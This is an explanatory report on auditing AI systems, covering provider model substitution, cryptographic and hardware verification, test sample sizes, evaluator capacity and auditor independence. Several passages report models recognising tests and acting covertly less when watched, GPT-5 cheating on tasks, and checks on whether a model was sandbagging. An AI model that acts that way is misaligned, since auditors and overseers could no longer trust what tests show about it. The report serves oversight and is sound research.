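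This test caught the same 60 substitutions and wrongly flagged none of the 30 honest services. Once the auditor has prepared the questions, a check costs at most $0.67, even for GPT-6 Astra. These are the inventors' own results, and later work questions whether any such test can recognize every honest variation. *CertClaim* (November 2026) points out that Fang and colleagues record each model in only one configuration, so a variant its developer has authorized may look more like another model. Miao's test, in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), needs 250 requests and detects most complete substitutions among 16 models, but changed settings can still cause it to flag a model that hasn't been replaced. *AgentProv* (2026) found that a provider's own instructions can cause false accusations in text-based tests, and proposes comparing which tools an AI agent chooses. New instructions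 could change those choices as well.

A provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model, perhaps at busy times, is harder to catch. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found that when a fifth of the answers came from a substitute, the 2024 test raised an alarm about as often as it would by chance. Fang and colleagues' method did better in simulations. But it caught the provider 95 per cent of the time only when at least 15 to 55 per cent of requests went to the substitute, depending on the two models, so a provider that swapped one request in twenty would probably pass.

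An auditor can therefore use these tests to decide which providers to question, but she would need a provider's records, or technical proof of which model it ran, to accuse it of fraud.

### When a model recognizes a test

A model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested, even when auditors test the same model with the same instructions as the one in use. Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which (*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, 2025). The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on AUROC, a measure of how well it told the two apart, on which guessing scores 0.5. The human baseline scored 0.92.

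That experiment measured what models can do when asked. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test without being asked in about 13 per cent of conversations with an automated auditor. This figure is a minimum, since a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

Recognising a test also appears to change how models behave. OpenAI and Apollo Research found in 2025 that models acted covertly less often when their written reasoning mentioned a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the models' behaviour changed too, which suggests that awareness of being tested was a cause.

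Suppose that the chatbot that explains rejections to job applicants lies in a share *b* of conversations it takes to be real and in a smaller share *c* of those it takes to be tests. If it recognizes a share *r* of the auditor's conversations, she will measure

observed rate = (1 − *r*) × *b* + *r* × *c*

If the chatbot lies in 5 per cent of real conversations, never lies in a test it recognizes, and recognizes 80 per cent of tests, the auditor will find lies in only 1 per cent of her tests. She could correct this figure if she knew what share of tests the chatbot recognizes, but its remarks about being tested would give her only a lower limit on that share.

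When a model recognizes that it may be in a test, an auditor can be left unable to reach a conclusion. In February 2026, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed that Apollo had declined to give a formal assessment of the model. Apollo saw no flagrant misconduct in preliminary tests, but the model often mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore thought the results would reveal little without substantial further work. Declining to give an assessment was better than issuing a clean report. Auditors can make tests harder to recognize by building them from records of real use, which is another reason for them to want access to those records.

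If a model misbehaves after recognizing that it is being tested, the auditor has still found a fault. Recognition also matters less for a simple hiring model than for a chatbot that can reason about its situation.

### Proving which model gave an answer

With the company's help, an auditor can get stronger evidence than statistics can provide. *API-TAIL* (2026), which describes another statistical test, notes that cooperating providers can already have their models' answers verified, even though the same model can give slightly different numbers on different machines. The three main verification techniques all need the company to take part.

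#### Commitments

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single weight in a model's file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same string.

At the time of the audit, the company hashes the model's weights, instructions and filter settings, and publishes the result. The auditor confirms that the files she is testing produce that hash. If there is a later dispute, a court or regulator can demand the files and hash them again, so the company cannot pretend that the auditor tested something else.

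A company can commit to the audited version of a model by publishing its hash, which an ordinary computer can calculate in under an hour even for a very large model. But the hash only identifies the audited version, and the company could still serve its customers a different model.

#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can link the commitment to a particular answer. A model computes its answer through a long series of additions and multiplications on the prompt and the weights. The company's computer expresses these steps as equations and produces a short proof that weights matching the published hash give this answer to this prompt. The auditor can check the proof quickly and learns nothing else about the weights.

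Producing the proof takes the most computation. Chauvin and colleagues noted in 2025 that for a model with 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have, it took several minutes and the proof was about 200 kilobytes. They judged that this took too much computation for a busy service. These figures are for a method published in 2024, and newer methods may be faster. They also describe TOPLOC, a technique that needs less computation, in which the provider supplies a compact fingerprint of the calculation instead of a full proof. Someone who holds the weights can check the fingerprint by repeating the calculation.

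The company need not prove every answer. It could commit to a record of all of them and let the auditor choose some at random for proof afterwards. If a share *s* of the answers came from another model, and she checked *n* of them, her chance of catching at least one would be

1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

If a provider substitutes 5 per cent of answers, 100 checks have a 99.4 per cent chance of catching at least one substitution. The same provider would probably have passed the statistical tests.

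A proof of this kind doesn't show whether the answer is true or safe. It also covers only the calculations the company has written into it. If a separate filter then rewrites the answer, or the chatbot has looked something up on the web, a valid proof may not describe what the user saw.

#### Attestation by secure hardware

Some chips can report what they are running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the machine starts, the hardware hashes the software and the model loaded into its protected area. The auditor sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the hash. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records and compares the hash with that of the audited version. Because the random number is new each time, the company can't replay an old reply.

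Attestation takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof because the model runs almost as usual. In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100 chip, the protected mode slowed most typical requests to language models by less than 7 per cent. Attestation can also cover instructions and filters if they run inside the protected area.

However, the auditor has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's defences. In October 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could forge attestations from several current products. That is a serious weakness for audits, because the company under audit usually owns the machines or rents them from a business partner. Independent inspection of the data centre would help. The auditor must also confirm that customers' requests go to the attested machine and not to another one. Engineers can make this possible by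 tying the connection's encryption to the attestation.

None of the three techniques would have settled the argument over Claude and the voting questions, because the dispute was about the safeguards around the model. Anthropic accepted that the testers had reached Claude, so proof would have helped only if it had also covered those safeguards.

### Keeping an audit up to date

Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit finding should state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. An audit of the hiring software might be valid for one version of the model, one set of instructions and a given range of cut-off scores. When the vendor replaced the model in March, the supermarket would have to stop calling the software audited until someone had checked the new version. They also propose periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such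 as a company's safety culture, with extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. Automated checks would monitor the live service for changes.

For this to work, the auditor has to be told about changes. Providers did not answer Chauvin and colleagues' questions, which suggests that they won't volunteer this information, so a contract or a law would have to require it. It would also have to define which changes count as major. A new version number is a poor guide, because the altered instructions that caused trouble with Grok involved no new model. A better rule would require the company to run a fixed set of tests after every change and notify the auditor when any result moved by more than an agreed amount. The auditor would also keep some tests secret so that the company could not tune the system to pass them.

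Auditors can check a company's notices by repeating tests on the live product. In September 2024 AlgorithmWatch tested four models with 817 prompts about elections in three German states. It told the companies what it had found on the first two elections, held on 1 September, then used the third, three weeks later, to see whether anything had improved. Only Microsoft's answers changed. Fortune (2025) reported that MIT researchers put 12,000 questions to a dozen models almost every day from July to November 2024, during the American presidential campaign, and that the traits the models associated with each candidate shifted. A single test in July would have missed this, though repeated tests alone cannot show whether a company's update or something else caused a shift.

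The company should not know when these checks are coming. An auditor who uses a special account, or announces the week of her visit, may get a service prepared for her. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars produced less pollution in official tests than on the road. Researchers had exposed the difference by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving. An auditor can similarly test a chatbot in ordinary use by paying for it as any customer would, from accounts the company cannot connect with her, and asking questions that look like everyone else's. Fang and colleagues designed their factual questions partly for this reason, and an auditor can replace them with new ones at any time.

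Unannounced checks cover only what a customer can access, so they cannot replace white-box tests. An auditor can combine the two by testing one committed version in depth and then comparing the live service with it. For the supermarket's software, she could keep a few hundred applications whose scores she recorded during the audit and resubmit some of them every week, mixed in with real ones. If the model always gives the same application the same score, a single changed score would show that somebody had altered the system.

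## Skills, time and money: what a competent audit takes

An auditor can detect changes to hiring software by resubmitting the same few hundred applications every week. She needs many more cases to establish that the software is fair or that its chatbot gives accurate answers, and she needs people who know how to choose and judge those cases.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose she wants to show that the chatbot gives rejected applicants a false reason in fewer than 1 in 100 conversations. If it does so in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* random tests all come back clean is

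(1 − *p*)ⁿ

She needs enough tests to bring this chance down to 5 per cent. A clean run would then be so unlikely from a chatbot that fails at rate *p* or more that she could rule out such a rate with 95 per cent confidence. For small values of *p*, the answer is

*n* ≈ 3/*p*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table's last column assumes that an expert takes ten minutes to check each conversation.

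| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, all without a failure | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 |

Five thousand hours is about three years' work for one person. A test plan that allows one failure needs more tests, about 474 for the 1-in-100 claim. Even a very low failure rate can mean a lot of harm in a popular product. A chatbot that fails once in 10,000 conversations will fail about 1,000 times a day if it handles 10 million conversations daily.

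To compare two groups, the auditor needs a different formula. If the software selects a share *p*₁ of men and *p*₂ of women, and she has *n* applications from each group, the margin of error on the gap is

margin = 1.96 × √[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* ]

Each term under the root measures how much one group's rate varies by chance. Multiplying by 1.96 makes the range wide enough to include the true gap in about 95 of 100 audits.

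Take software that selects 20 per cent of men and 16 per cent of women. With 100 applications per group, the margin is about 11 percentage points, so an auditor who measured the 4-point gap could not even say which sex the software favoured. For a margin of two points she needs

*n* = 1.96² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.84) / 0.02² ≈ 2,830

applications from each group. Halving the margin again, to one point, takes four times as many.

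Even a sample of 2,830 per group would not settle whether this software meets the four-fifths rule, because its true ratio is 16/20, exactly 0.80. With a margin of error of two points, the gap could be anywhere from 2 to 6 points. If the men's rate is 20 per cent, the ratio could then be anywhere from about 0.7 to 0.9. An audit report that gives a ratio without its range therefore does not show how close the decision was.

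Both formulas assume that the auditor draws her cases at random from those the system meets in use, and that each case is independent of the others. If she makes up 300 questions herself, a clean result shows only that the chatbot rarely fails on questions like hers. If she writes 30 questions and words each in ten ways, she has fewer than 300 independent tests, because a chatbot that handles one wording well will probably handle the others. Statisticians correct for this with

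effective *n* = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*]

where *m* is the number of wordings per question and *ρ* is how strongly their results go together, from 0 to 1. With *ρ* at 0.5, her 300 tests are worth about 55, and she can rule out only failure rates above about 5.5 per cent.

An auditor who deliberately looks for failures will usually find serious faults sooner than one who samples at random. But the share of her attacks that succeed is not a measure of how often ordinary users will encounter those faults, so a thorough audit needs both kinds of test.

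### Why general-purpose systems are harder to test

The hiring software does one job, and the supermarket's files contain thousands of real examples of it. Nobody has a complete list of what people do with a general-purpose chatbot, so an auditor can't draw a random sample unless the company shares its records. With agents, a single test can also last for hours.

METR, a non-profit evaluator, measures agents by their "time horizon", the length of task they can complete in half their attempts, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

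METR has to ask people to do a task to find out how long it takes. Three people attempting one 27-hour task would need 81 hours of skilled work, and an evaluation needs many tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an expanded set of 228 tasks, of which only 31 took people eight hours or longer.

That shortage makes the results imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the model had succeeded at nearly all the tasks in the test, and that METR had often guessed how long people would take on the longest tasks instead of timing them. Analysts' choices also matter more when a model fails few tasks. Correcting one statistical mistake cut recent models' results by up to 20 per cent, according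 to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

The overall trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any one model's score. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every set of assumptions tried. However, a systematic error in the times recorded for humans to complete the tasks could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This uncertainty is a problem for auditors, who usually have to judge one model before its release.

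A 50 per cent success rate is also a low standard for an agent that handles money or medical records. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring what models can do with 99 per cent reliability would take many more tasks, all of them very short. By the arithmetic above, the 228 tasks are too few. Even if they were a random sample of real work and a model completed every one, the auditor could rule out only failure rates above about 1.3 per cent.

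METR's tasks also differ from most jobs, which are messier, involve other people and have no automatic measure of success. Agents do substantially worse when graders assess their work as a whole than when a program checks whether it passes. METR's November update therefore added open-ended tasks that need human judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

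Evaluators also have to keep replacing tests that become too easy as models improve. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many biology test tasks no longer distinguished between models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that might matter for real-world risks. Only people who know the biology can write more of these difficult tasks.

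Even expert auditors with deep access don't always reach a firm answer. METR spent part of the autumn studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from the published report had several plausible interpretations, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports significant uncertainty among researchers at both organizations.

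### Staff, budgets and pay

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team should match the development team role for role, because nobody can audit work they don't understand. An audit of the hiring software might need a statistician, a software engineer and someone who knows how recruiters work. Auditing a leading chatbot would also require security specialists, virologists and psychiatrists, among others. Chiodo added that auditors mainly need access to the company's people, because even a million documents are useless with nobody to explain them.

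Few organizations employ all these specialists. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia to cover the gaps. This is sensible, although each additional firm gives more people access to the developer's secrets.

*Public vs Private Bodies*, a 2024 paper by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares nine auditing systems, mostly American, in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They estimate that a public body auditing advanced AI in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff. They call this a first, simplistic estimate, and they did not measure whether better-staffed regulators produced better audits. Still, it suggests that even the UK AI Security Institute, with £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, is small for the job. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies run the most safety-critical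 tests, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access, and leave black-box tests and reviews of companies' governance and security largely to private auditors under public supervision.

Non-profit evaluators work on a smaller scale. In 2025, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy invited proposals for work on AI evaluation and expected to give between $200,000 and $5 million for projects lasting six months to two years. METR credits eleven people with its November update.

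By contrast, OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, the research group Epoch AI estimates. That is some 80 times the British institute's annual budget. An auditor does not need to match this spending, because testing a model costs far less than training one, but she does have to compete with developers for staff. In 2025 the British institute advertised technical posts for roughly £65,000 to £145,000, while Anthropic offered more than $300,000 a year, before shares, for many research posts. Stein and colleagues used salaries to gauge how rare an auditor's skills are, and counted a nuclear cybersecurity analyst earning $122,000 as only moderately specialized.

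### Weeks to test, months between models

SecureBio, a non-profit that tests whether AI could help people misuse biology, published the timetable of a pre-release audit in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI gave SecureBio access to the model on 26 October and received preliminary findings four days later. On 6 November OpenAI supplied updated launch candidates. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and the model went on sale on 17 November.

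The evaluators thus had 15 weekdays in all, and about a week with the launch candidates. Charnock and colleagues recommend at least 20 working days even for a low-risk model. SecureBio could work this fast because it had already built its tests and had virologists on staff to question the model by hand. Auditors need funding between audits to prepare in this way.

The short audit still found a fault and got it fixed. One benchmark consists of requests for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With OpenAI's separate safety filters switched off, earlier models had refused every request, but the new one refused only 2.1 per cent. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all. The versions with the filters on had refused every request, so the fault would have mattered only if someone had got past the filters or had permission to use the model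 without them. Even a perfect score has a margin of error. If the benchmark contained 100 requests, a model that refused them all might still comply with up to 3 per cent of similar ones.

Developers release models quickly enough to keep auditors constantly busy. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after its predecessor. If five developers kept up that pace, they would release 24 models a year. At 20 working days per model, the minimum tests would occupy two teams all year, leaving no time to investigate accidents or write new tests. A slower audit risks being out of date by the time it is finished, because at METR's estimated rate of progress, the tasks that models can complete become about ten times as long in a year.

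### Using AI to read the evidence

Auditors can save time by having an AI system read the evidence and pass the suspicious parts to a person. METR did this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before release in 2025. An AI review of the model's written reasoning found many cases of the model cheating on tasks, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025*. The review also helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

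Suppose an auditor has 10,000 transcripts of an agent's work, and the agent cheated in 20 of them. An AI reader that catches 90 per cent of the cheating and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest transcripts will leave her about 118 to read, 18 of which contain real cheating. This saves her most of the reading, but the other two cases are among the almost 9,900 transcripts that no person has read.

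In practice the auditor won't know the reader's error rates. If she reads 300 of the unflagged transcripts at random and finds no cheating, she can conclude only that the reader missed it in fewer than 1 per cent of them, which could still be nearly 100 transcripts. She would do better to plant transcripts in which she knows the agent cheated. If the reader flags all of 60 planted cases, it probably misses fewer than 5 per cent of cases like those. It may still miss a form of cheating she hasn't thought of.

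An auditor who uses a reader model from the company she is auditing takes on further risks. The reader may share the tested model's blind spots, because the company trained both on similar data with similar methods. The company might also see her queries and learn what she suspects. According to Krywko, researchers at the non-profit Transluce reported in August that leading models behave somewhat differently depending on who they appear to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but they give an auditor a reason to check that the reader's answers don't change when she appears to work for someone else.

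Using a rival company's model avoids some of these problems but may require the auditor to send one developer's secrets to another. The safest choice is usually a model with public weights that she runs on her own computers, or in the developer's secure room if the evidence can't leave it. Such models tend to be less capable than the best closed ones, so she should measure the difference by testing both on the same planted cases.

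### How well models judge safety research

An auditor may also have to judge a company's plans for making its models safe. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a similar skill by asking models to choose the better of two proposals for safety research.

A Claude model wrote the proposals. For each topic, four experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 comparisons where the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points. They estimated that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

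With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so Fable 5's true score could be anywhere from slightly better than guessing to not far below the human estimate. The human estimate is also approximate. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 per cent.

A reader who commented on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the test was unfair to both the researchers and Fable 5. By the reader's calculation, the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 did little reasoning and could not search the web. More time might improve both scores. The labels also record which proposal the researchers preferred, and nobody carried out the research to check their judgment.

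Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents. The sample is too small to rank these models reliably, but the results give an auditor no reason to let any of them decide whether a safety plan is sound.

Before the researchers in the experiment talked to each other, they agreed only 53 per cent of the time. After discussion, they agreed on 68 per cent of the judgements they felt strongly confident about. Some disagreements arose because one person had misread a proposal. An audit that relies on a single expert's grades could easily include such mistakes, so two experts should grade at least a sample separately and then compare their grades.

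### Standards for auditors

No agreed standard specifies how many tests a rigorous audit of a leading model needs, who should grade them or what result counts as a pass. Governments have started with more general guidance. In July, NAAIMES (2026), a network of government bodies from nine countries and the EU, completed its first best-practice document for third-party evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the EU's AI Office held on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be.

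The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, has also written a standard, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* (AEF-1). Under AEF-1, the developer must not control the evaluator's organization or finances, and the evaluator must disclose possible conflicts of interest, including shares that a competitor holds in the evaluator. For each assessment, the evaluator answers a checklist of questions about these conditions, as SecureBio did in its full report on GPT-6.2 Astra.

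Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds the standard long but weak. It is about 19 pages long, while the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' conflict-of-interest policy is about one. Almost all of its 39 references concern AI, although medicine has studied conflicts of interest for decades. For example, the checklist covers whether evaluators currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently did.

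The completed checklist shows what the evaluator has declared about her independence, but it doesn't establish her competence. She could have no ties to the company and still test only 100 applications per group when she needed 2,830. SecureBio goes further than AEF-1 in one useful respect by keeping some of its test questions private. A competence standard could also require every report to state the number of cases, how the auditor chose them, who graded them and the margin of error.

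Accreditation would let somebody check an auditor's skills before a company or regulator relied on her. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a formal process with minimum benchmarks for auditors and direct government oversight of auditing firms. Brundage and colleagues propose several grades of certificate, with specialist endorsements, so that a firm qualified to test hiring software could not present itself as an expert on biological weapons. They also want a body that can withdraw accreditation from auditors who do poor work.

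The auditing games that researchers already play would test these skills better than a written exam. The accrediting body could give candidates several models with hidden faults, and some with none, and count how many they judged correctly. It would have to keep building new models, since candidates would soon learn the old answers.

Accreditation also has drawbacks. If too few auditors qualify, companies will have to wait for audits or governments will lower the standard. And if only accredited auditors may test a system or publish results, the rule would shut out people like Buolamwini and Gebru, who tested face-analysis products without anybody's approval. A law could avoid excluding them by requiring accreditation only for the audits it makes compulsory.

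## Who chooses, pays and edits the auditor

A qualified auditor can still have reasons to be lenient with a company. The vendor of the hiring software might choose her, pay her and read her report before anyone else. She may be able to turn a failing ratio of 0.79 into a pass by leaving out a batch of odd applications or handling missing data differently, without inventing any numbers.

### How a company can influence its auditor

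A vendor can influence an audit from the start by interviewing several firms and hiring the one that sounds most accommodating. During the audit, the vendor controls the auditor's budget and decides whether to renew the contract for the next year. The auditor's firm may also sell the vendor tax advice or software, and earn more from those sales than from the audit.

Even an unpaid auditor needs the vendor's permission to examine the next version of the software. She may also hope to work for the vendor one day, or have friends who already do. And if the contract lets the vendor edit her report, the vendor can remove a finding she reported honestly.

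Raji and colleagues argue that a company can manipulate a consultant's audit if it controls publication. As evidence, they cite conflicting accounts of the consulting company ORCAA's audit of HireVue, which sells hiring software. They also warn that a non-disclosure agreement can let a company choose which findings to conceal.

### When leniency pays

A simple model shows how these pressures add up. A lenient report pays the auditor when

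*r* × *F* > *q* × *L*

Here *r* is the extra chance of losing the client if her report is adverse, and *F* is what she would earn from that client in future. The chance that somebody exposes a lenient report is *q*, and *L* is what exposure would cost her in fines, lawsuits and lost clients.

In an example with invented figures, an adverse report raises the auditor's chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, and the client's future fees are worth $20 million. There is a 5 per cent chance that someone will expose a lenient report, which would cost the auditor $50 million.

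- Expected loss from an adverse report: 0.3 × $20 million = $6 million
- Expected loss from a lenient report: 0.05 × $50 million = $2.5 million

The auditor's expected payoff is $3.5 million higher if she is lenient than if she is honest. If a regulator starts to repeat some of her tests and the chance of exposure rises to 15 per cent, the expected loss from a lenient report becomes $7.5 million, and honesty is the better choice by $1.5 million. The two choices pay equally when the chance of exposure is 12 per cent.

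Other business with the vendor raises the tipping point. If the vendor would also buy $30 million of consulting from the auditor's firm, *F* rises to $50 million and an adverse report costs her $15 million on average. Honesty would then pay only if the chance of exposure were above 30 per cent. For an auditor who charges nothing, *F* is whatever she thinks future access to the company is worth.

Few auditors make this calculation deliberately. An auditor who likes a client and wants to keep it may sincerely interpret unclear evidence in the client's favour. The threat of a fine does little to prevent this, because she doesn't believe she is doing anything wrong. Taking away the client's power to choose her is more likely to help, because she then has less reason to please the client.

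### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on what happens when companies lose this power comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. A court-ordered scheme already required the more polluting factories there to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who reported to the state's pollution regulator.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to change the auditing rules for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). For two years, each of these factories got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a common pool whatever she found. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their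 readings were accurate. The other factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was about 59 per cent. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, as if auditors had chosen numbers only low enough to pass.

Auditors in the reformed group were 80 per cent less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it wasn't. Some auditors worked for factories in both groups, and the difference remained when the researchers compared each of these auditors' reports across the two groups. The reform had therefore changed how individual auditors behaved, rather than only bringing in more honest ones.

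Factories in the reformed group also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

In the model, random assignment and pooled fees brought *r* close to zero, because auditors no longer lost clients by filing adverse reports. The repeated measurements raised *q*. Since the researchers introduced these changes together, nobody knows how much each would have achieved alone. A government that adopted only the pooled fees and let companies keep choosing their auditors might not get the same result.

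### Enron and the rules that followed

The American energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved accounts that hid large debts. Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work in 2000. In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. An internal email about the meeting, which Congress later released, mentions that fees could reach $100 million a year. In March, after Enron complained, Andersen stopped one of its accounting experts, Carl Bass, from advising on Enron's accounts. Bass had objected to some of Enron's methods.

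The exposure of its conduct at Enron destroyed Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice after its staff shredded Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients and almost all its staff.

*L* could hardly have been larger for Andersen, so severe punishment alone does not guarantee an honest audit. Enron's fees were less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, and a firm weighing its interests as a whole would have given up the client. But the partner who ran the Enron account in Houston had far more to lose from an angry client than the firm did. The model must therefore cover the people who write the report as well as their employer.

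Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which reduced a company's power over its auditor in several ways. Independent directors, not managers, now hire the auditor and set the fee. The Act bars audit firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and requires them to replace the partner in charge of each audit every five years. If a company hires someone who worked on its audit as chief executive or into a top finance job within a year, it must find a new auditor. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can punish them. The board is funded by compulsory fees, so it doesn't depend on the goodwill of any one firm.

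Audited companies still pay their auditors, however, and in its 2023 inspections the board found serious deficiencies in about 46 per cent of the audits it reviewed. Inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. A deficiency means the auditor did too little work to support her opinion, but the accounts may still have been right.

### How far these lessons carry over to AI

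Both cases support taking the choice of auditor away from the company, but AI audits differ in ways that would make the reforms harder to copy.

A second engineer can hold a probe in the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. Some AI tests can be repeated in the same way. A second auditor could resubmit the same 2,830 applications from each group and recalculate the ratio. A regulator who collected many such audits could also look for the pattern found in Gujarat. Many ratios at 0.80 and 0.81 with hardly any at 0.79 would suggest that auditors were nudging results over the threshold. But nobody can re-measure a judgement that a developer's safety plan is sound. Experienced researchers often disagree about safety proposals, so a second opinion that differed from the first would be weak evidence that the first was wrong.

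Gujarat's regulator also had plenty of auditors to assign, and the work was fairly standard. Only a few organizations can test a frontier model for its ability to help make biological weapons. Picking between two of them by lottery would still stop the developer from choosing its auditor, but the team picked might have the wrong skills.

The biggest difference is whether the audit is compulsory. Gujarat's factories could not refuse an audit, and companies listed on American stock exchanges must publish audited accounts. Where no law requires an AI audit, a developer that dislikes the auditor assigned to it can refuse the audit. The fall in pollution probably also depended on the regulator's power to punish or close a factory, so accurate reports about an AI system may change little if nobody has the power to act on them.

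### Anthropic and Accenture

In September 2026 Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, meaning an outside evaluator who works inside the company with access close to an employee's. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking Anthropic's models to find faults and testing their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity in this area. Anthropic acknowledges in the announcement that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

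Anthropic is paying Faculty directly for the work. It would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or a government, but neither source exists yet, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Under the stricter definition of a third party, which excludes a developer's contractors, Faculty is therefore a second-party evaluator, however honest its staff are.

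The two companies also do a lot of other business together. Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as Stanciuc points out. In December 2025 the two companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help other companies adopt Claude, and Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on it. Accenture therefore sells services that depend on the reputation of the models it evaluates. If Faculty found a serious fault in Claude, Accenture might upset a business partner and have to explain the fault to its customers.

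American rules prohibit financial auditors from doing most kinds of joint business with the companies they audit. In 2004 a judge at the Securities and Exchange Commission barred Ernst & Young from taking on new public companies as audit clients for six months because of its business ties with the software maker PeopleSoft. Ernst & Young had audited PeopleSoft's accounts while its consultants helped customers install PeopleSoft's products. Accenture's case closely resembles this one, but no such rule covers AI evaluators.

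Accenture earns tens of billions of dollars a year and could survive losing Anthropic's business. It also has a reputation to protect with other clients. These are good reasons to expect it to avoid outright fraud, but Andersen was large and well regarded too. Faculty's managers are a greater concern, because their unit may depend on this contract much more than Accenture as a whole does. A stronger arrangement would keep their pay and promotion separate from sales of Claude services and let them publish an adverse finding without approval from anyone at Accenture who works on those sales.

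In October, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should neither own shares in the company they evaluate nor depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could pass or fail that test under different readings of "depend", because a contract that makes up a tiny part of its income could still be most of the income of the team that writes the report.

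### METR's free credits and need for access

METR does not accept payment from AI companies for its assessments. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need their fees. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator that relies on large donors should also tell readers who those donors are and what stakes they hold in AI.

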